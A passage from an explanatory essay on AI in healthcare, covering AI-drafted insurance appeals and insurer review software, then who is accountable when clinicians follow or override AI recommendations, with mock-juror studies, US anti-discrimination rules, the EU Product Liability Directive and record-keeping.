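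A company's own success rate wouldn't settle the question either. Winning 80% of Medicare Advantage appeals, for example, would be about the same as the overall rate in 2024. A service might also turn away weak cases, which would make its record look better. A fair test would compare similar patients who appealed with and without the tool, preferably assigned at random.

The tools could still do a lot of good without raising the success rate, by getting more people to appeal. In the earlier example, suppose another 100 of the 1,000 patients appealed because of the tools and half of them won. The success rate would fall from 80% to 65%, but 50 more patients would get their care. Researchers should therefore count how many additional people appeal as well as how many appeals succeed.

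The main risk in the letters is invented evidence. A language model may cite a study that doesn't exist or misdescribe a real guideline, and a reviewer who notices may distrust the rest of the appeal. The patient or her doctor should open every source the letter cites and check each medical claim against her records. Accurately quoting an error in those records is no better than inventing evidence, so Grace should make sure her appeal doesn't repeat the false leg weakness from her old note, even though it would help her case.

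Patients also give up some privacy. KFF notes that HIPAA applies to health plans and health care providers but not to technology companies that patients give their records to. Depending on its terms and other laws, such a company could sell the data or use it to train AI. Grace could remove her name and membership number before uploading anything. She could also ask her clinic to draft the appeal, since a company that handles records for the clinic normally has to follow HIPAA.

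### When software reads the appeal too

Insurers may respond to AI-drafted appeals by using AI to read them. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, which summarises a paper by an advocacy group, says that patents filed by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that could write requests, approve or deny them, appeal denials and review the appeals. The article acknowledges that a patent doesn't show that a company uses the technology.

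Some automation would help patients. If an insurer refused to cover a scan because a page was missing and the appeal supplies it, software could approve the scan within seconds. Reviewers would then have more time for difficult appeals, and they will need that time if AI makes appeals easier to file and their number doubles.

The second review may not be independent of the first, because the rules require a new person on appeal but don't clearly require new software. Suppose the program that left Grace's cancer out of the first summary also condenses her eleven-page appeal into five lines for the new reviewer. If it leaves out the cancer again, he will probably make the same mistake as his colleague. Longer AI-written letters make this more likely, because they give a busy reviewer more reason to rely on the summary. Grace's doctor should put the cancer in the first sentence and keep the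 letter short.

Mello and colleagues propose having a professional review complex requests without an AI summary. This safeguard would make just as much sense for appeals, and it would leave patients less dependent on external review, which few of them reach.

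## Who is accountable when a reviewed recommendation causes harm

Winning an appeal can get Grace a scan, but a patient who has already been harmed may want compensation, an explanation, or assurance that the same thing won't happen to anyone else. If a clinician approved or rejected an AI recommendation before the harm occurred, it can be hard to say who owes the patient any of these.

### A nodule that may or may not be cancer

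*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) describes a routine version of the problem. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what she believes is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the output, the patient may have unnecessary tests or treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and if the tool was right, she has delayed cancer treatment and may be liable.

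Suppose an AI tool recommends a biopsy for a thyroid nodule that an endocrinologist considers benign, and that 4 of every 100 such nodules are cancer. Ordering a biopsy for all 100 patients would find the 4 cancers but put 96 people through an unnecessary needle test. Overriding the tool every time would spare those 96 people but delay 4 diagnoses. Reasonable doctors could disagree about which is better, particularly because many small thyroid cancers grow so slowly that they never cause harm. But if the endocrinologist overrides the tool and the patient has cancer, it will look as though the endocrinologist ignored a correct warning.

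The endocrinologist decided whether to order a biopsy, and she could examine Ruth, ask about her family history and look at earlier scans. She didn't choose the tool, and she probably doesn't know the 4% figure.

The hospital bought the tool, set the length of the appointment and decided how much paperwork an override requires. It could have estimated the 4% by following up with patients whose flags its doctors had overridden.

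The developer chose the training images and the threshold at which the tool flags an image. It may know from its own tests that the tool often mistakes a certain kind of cyst for cancer. But it has never seen Ruth and may never learn what happened to her.

### Four kinds of accountability

People who ask who is accountable may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ.

| | The test in plain terms | Where the rule comes from | What can follow |
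|---|---|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | Did they know enough, and have enough control, for blame to be fair? | No legal rule | Blame, an apology, a change of practice |
| Professional discipline | Is this clinician fit to practise? | UK: the Medical Act 1983. US: state licensing laws | Conditions, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Negligence | Did someone who owed the patient reasonable care fail to give it, and did that cause the harm? | UK: common law. US: state law. EU: each country's own law | Compensation from the clinician or hospital, and sometimes the developer |
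| Product liability | Was the product defective, and did the defect cause the harm? | EU: a directive. UK: the Consumer Protection Act 1987. US: state law | Compensation, usually from the manufacturer |

Professional discipline is mainly meant to protect future patients. One honest misjudgment of a cyst would rarely end a doctor's career, but a doctor who approved every AI recommendation without checking it could lose her licence even if no patient had yet been harmed.

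The outcome of a negligence claim depends heavily on what other doctors would have done. An English court will usually find that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her decision and that opinion has a logical basis. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares the United States and Germany. American juries choose between experts hired by each side, while German judges usually rely on a court-appointed expert. In both countries, the standard has moved from customary practice towards what a competent physician would do in the circumstances.

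Ruth's endocrinologist would have a good defence if other specialists would also have called the nodule a cyst. Pathologists in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops assumed that only errors, not differences of professional opinion, would lead to liability, but the paper cautions that courts may not distinguish between the two as doctors do. Ruth would also have to show that the delay made her worse off, which may be difficult with a slow-growing cancer.

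She would have no claim against the developer for the flag itself, because the tool was right. Product liability matters more if the endocrinologist defers to a false alarm. Even then, an American developer may have a defence. In most states, makers of prescription drugs and devices can meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A developer that instructs doctors to verify every output could argue that it has met that duty.

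No court seems to have published a ruling yet on whether a clinician was negligent for following or overriding a medical AI recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that most malpractice cases settle privately and that the rest can take years. The lawsuits against insurers over automated denials concern coverage, not clinician negligence.

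### The moral crumple zone

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who in effect become the final guarantors of software they didn't build. Regulators borrowed the idea from engineering, and it lets hospitals start using new systems sooner. But it assumes that clinicians who are already short of time can look after patients and reliably catch the errors of a system whose workings they can't see. The problem is probably worst for tools that no regulator has assessed. According to the article, these often include risk scores that emergency departments develop themselves and general-purpose generative AI in primary care.

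Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* makes a similar complaint about manufacturers, saying that the clinician's check has become a "crutch" they use to shift risk from their products onto users.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that responsibility can end up with a person who had little control over what the system did. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

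Many doctors expect to be that operator. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* thought that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, the colleague would still be at fault. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. These expectations and preferences don't show whom courts will blame.

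Elish's idea doesn't fit every case where a doctor is blamed. It applies to Ruth's endocrinologist if she had ninety seconds and no earlier scans to compare. If she had twenty minutes, the old scans and full authority to order a biopsy, she had enough control to be rightly held responsible for a careless decision.

### Why a clinician should still answer for her judgment

The usual view is that medicine needs an identifiable person who answers for each decision. KevinMD's *AI governance in health care* (2026), written by a physician who builds such systems, argues that responsibility and liability never transfer to software, and that a system which subtly moves decisions away from the clinician only hides the risk. One participant in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops argued that humans must bear responsibility in safety-critical work because AI systems find correlations but don't exercise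 judgment as doctors do.

There are good reasons to hold the reviewing doctor accountable. Software can't lose a licence, apologise to the patient or explain its reasoning to her. If responsibility is spread across a purchasing committee, a developer and five clinicians, each may assume somebody else is checking. A doctor who knows she will have to defend her decision has a reason to check the recommendation carefully.

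But the reply shows only that some human must be accountable, which could include the people who chose the threshold or the length of the appointment. The endocrinologist can answer for how she examined Ruth and weighed the flag, but she can't reasonably answer for a known software fault that nobody told her about. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality" of modern medical technology and practice.

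### A fairer division

A fair division of responsibility would reflect the information, time and authority each party had. The conditions for meaningful oversight that Duke Health summarises can guide this division as well as the design of the review. If the hospital failed to provide one of those conditions, it should bear the responsibility it would otherwise have placed on the doctor.

Suppose the endocrinologist wrongly overrides the flag on Ruth's nodule. If the endocrinologist had what she needed and didn't bother to look at the earlier scans, most of the blame is hers. If the hospital booked patients every five minutes, it should answer for making a careful look impossible. If the developer knew the tool had raised so many false alarms that doctors had stopped believing it, and didn't say so, the developer should answer for that.

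More than one of these can be true at once. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, so finding the hospital at fault doesn't excuse a careless doctor. The case is more awkward when everybody had a little control and nobody did anything clearly wrong. Ruth would then have to work out which of three parties to pursue, and each would blame the other two.

Ideally, one organisation would answer to the patient first and recover money from the others later. English hospital care already works roughly like this, because patients normally claim against the NHS trust rather than the doctor it employs. In the United States, many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which can make it harder to hold the hospital liable for their mistakes.

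The Regulatory Review reports that Price wants regulators and hospitals to narrow clinicians' role to clearly defined tasks, supported by training and monitoring. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision. A developer whose product had passed such an evaluation would struggle to argue that the doctor was supposed to catch its mistakes. But there might be no doctor who had looked at a given output and could explain it to the patient.

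### What mock jurors decide

Without court rulings, the best evidence on who gets blamed comes from experiments in which ordinary people judge invented malpractice cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants heard different things about AI. In the brain bleed case:

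- with no mention of AI, just over 56% sided with the patient;
- when the AI had missed the bleed too, 50% did;
- when the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% did.

The radiologist lost far more support by disagreeing with a correct AI than they gained by agreeing with a mistaken one. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

Part of the penalty is reasonable. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible, and a radiologist who was warned should look harder. But jurors hear only about the case in which the warning was right. In Ruth's example, a doctor who overrides the tool is right 96 times out of 100, and a juror who doesn't know that will judge the doctor too harshly.

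Information about errors did change people's minds. When the AI had also missed the bleed and participants learned its false omission rate (the share of its negative results that are wrong), support for the patient fell from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right until they are told otherwise. Participants may also have reasoned that if a program rarely misses bleeds, the one it missed must have been hard to see.

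A follow-up study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether people judge a radiologist differently if she reads a scan without the AI before seeing its result. The counts here come from the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged, after which the patient received a blood thinner and suffered brain damage. Of the participants told that she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told that she read it once without the AI and again with it.

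The difference of 22 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 points. The study can't show whether jurors were impressed by the second look or by her having formed her own view first, since the two went together. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should lower the legal risk. That gives hospitals another reason to have reviewers record their judgment before they see the AI's, provided that the first read is a real assessment and not a formality for legal protection.

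### Blame when the AI suggests unusual treatment

Radiologists in these experiments either found something or missed it, but when an AI system advises on treatment, it may recommend something that most doctors wouldn't do. Tacconelli and colleagues studied this by repeating an American experiment from Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) and extending it to Germany. Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer who is harmed after a doctor gives her a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI system had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

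The table arranges the average ratings by the dose that Ella received.

| | 1,202 US adults | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Americans rated either dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, so even a doctor who gave standard care looked less reasonable if the AI had recommended something else. The German physicians were more forgiving overall, but they rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points lower when the AI had advised against it. Their views matter because German courts rely on physicians as experts. The AI's support made no clear difference to how German adults rated the non-standard dose.

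These effects are modest. Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards calling the doctor's decision reasonable even though Ella had come to harm. They also judged alone and online, while real jurors hear experts and argue with each other. The experiments ran in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. They are more useful for showing which way AI shifts blame than for predicting how often patients will win.

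### Why blame may encourage deference

Ruth's endocrinologist can be right or wrong in either direction, but only one of the four possible outcomes is legally dangerous for her.

| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the flag | An unnecessary biopsy, which rarely leads to a lawsuit | An early diagnosis |
| She overrides the flag | Ruth avoids a needle, and nobody notices | A late diagnosis, with the AI's warning as evidence against her |

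A radiologist who cares only about avoiding lawsuits should accept every AI flag, whether 4 in 100 of the disputed nodules are cancer or 1 in 10,000. The pressure to defer therefore doesn't depend on how good the tool is. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists are being pushed not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". This leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients, and higher healthcare costs for everyone.

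This incentive adds to automation bias, and training can't remove it, because even a doctor who knows the tool is wrong has a reason to follow it. If most doctors accept its flags, doing so could also become the customary practice against which experts judge the few who don't.

Fear of liability can also push clinicians to override the AI. If the tool had classified the nodule as benign but the endocrinologist was suspicious, ordering a biopsy would again be her safest choice. In diagnosis, fear of liability favours more testing, whether the AI or the clinician recommends it. It therefore does the most damage where false alarms are common and follow-up is harmful.

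Hospitals could reduce the pressure on doctors by giving them the tool's local error rates and promising to defend well-reasoned overrides. Courts could help by letting jurors hear how often the tool's flags are wrong, as well as that the flag in the case before them was right.

### What American hospitals must do about discrimination

A hospital has duties that no individual doctor could carry out, such as checking whether a tool treats some groups of patients worse than others. In the United States, a federal regulation under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, 45 CFR 92.210, sets out one of these duties. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* says the regulation bars healthcare providers and other covered organisations from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision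 support tools". These include much more than AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that even a paper triage flowchart counts, as do tools that analyse medical necessity.

*45 CFR 92.210* (2024), reproduced by CustomsMobile, adds two continuing duties. The organisation must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. If the thyroid tool uses Ruth's age and sex, her hospital must find this out and consider whether it disadvantages some patients.

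These two duties may not cover a tool like Optum's algorithm, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. A hospital could argue that such a tool doesn't "measure" race, so the hospital had no duty to identify it. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but only if a regulator or court treats an unintended effect as discrimination.

That has become less likely. In July 2026, HHS removed liability for discriminatory effects from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change took effect immediately, and HHS did not ask for public comment first. Section 92.210 is a separate regulation and is still in force. Hospitals had to comply with its duties by May 2025. A federal court later struck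 down parts of the wider rule, but the parts listed in HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) concern gender identity and do not include 92.210.

This doesn't amend 92.210, but it suggests that the department won't pursue a hospital whose software unintentionally disadvantages Black patients. The American College of Radiology had already called the department's enforcement plans unclear, after the department removed several compliance resources from its website and reorganised. Hospitals still have good reason to do the checks, because a biased tool would harm their own patients.

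### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Patients in the EU will have a stronger claim against the makers of defective software that reaches the market or enters service after 8 December 2026. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly counts software as a product, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not. The old rules will still apply to many tools that hospitals already use.

Suppose Ruth lives in Belgium and her hospital's thyroid tool is new enough to be covered. This time the endocrinologist defers to the tool's flag. The biopsy is inconclusive, and a surgeon removes half of Ruth's thyroid, damaging a nerve to her voice box. The nodule turns out to be benign.

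Ruth has to prove that the tool was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. A product is defective if, given its foreseeable uses, it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. A developer can foresee that busy doctors will sometimes trust a confidently worded warning, so Ruth could argue that the tool should have been safe even when used that way.

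Ruth needs more than one false alarm to prove a defect, because nobody is entitled to expect a tool that is never wrong. She could show, for example, that it flags far more benign cysts than the developer claimed. The evidence is on the developer's computers, but the directive helps her in two ways.

The first is *disclosure*. Once Ruth has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The developer can't refuse just because the material is a trade secret, although the court can take steps to keep it confidential. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which would help if it included a large volume of test results.

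The second is a set of *presumptions*. The court must presume that the tool was defective if any of these applies:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence it should;
- Ruth shows that the tool broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

If the tool was defective and Ruth's injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, she only has to show that it is likely. The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

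Under the directive, the developer still owes Ruth the full amount if a defect and somebody else's mistake together caused the harm. The endocrinologist's approval doesn't reduce that amount, and no contract with the hospital can limit it. The developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, so the hospital should read the contract before it buys the tool. This largely resolves Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint where compensation for defects is concerned, but it doesn't change how much time a doctor has to review an output.

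Under the directive, a hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. An emergency department that built its own risk score could be liable for defects in the score, though a public hospital might argue that it was not acting commercially.

If the software worked as well as anyone could expect and the doctor used it badly, Ruth would still have to bring an ordinary negligence claim under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

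### What to keep so that someone can reconstruct the decision

None of these rules helps much if nobody can establish what happened. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to show what caused a clinical error. A hospital can't fix that opacity, but it can keep a record of the system's inputs, its output and what the reviewer did with that output.

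| What to keep | What it could settle in Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Whether the hospital had tested this version or an update had changed it |
| Inputs | Whether the tool analysed the right images and had Ruth's correct details |
| Output as the reviewer saw it | Whether the screen showed a probability or a warning about cysts, or only "highly suspicious" |
| Reviewer's action | Whether she accepted or overrode the flag, and what she thought before she saw it |
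| Time spent | Whether she opened the images at all, and how many patients were waiting |
| Reason | What she relied on that day, as opposed to what she remembers three years later |

Running the images through the tool again is not a good substitute, because the developer may have replaced the model and the new version might not raise the same flag.

The time a reviewer spent on a recommendation is an unreliable guide by itself, but the day's schedule would show whether she could have taken longer.

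A short reason, such as "Simple cyst, unchanged since 2023," would be enough and could make a large difference to the endocrinologist. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. If the hospital keeps the AI's warning but not her reason for rejecting it, a jury will see much the same one-sided picture that produced the AI penalty.

Hospitals also need to keep these records for long enough. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but a missed thyroid cancer may take years to appear. Under the new directive, a patient generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant still has, so a hospital or developer that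 routinely deleted its logs after six months might not trigger the presumption of a defect. National courts may have their own ways of dealing with missing evidence, however. Keeping the logs for as long as patients have the right to sue would be safer for them and for doctors with good reasons for their decisions.
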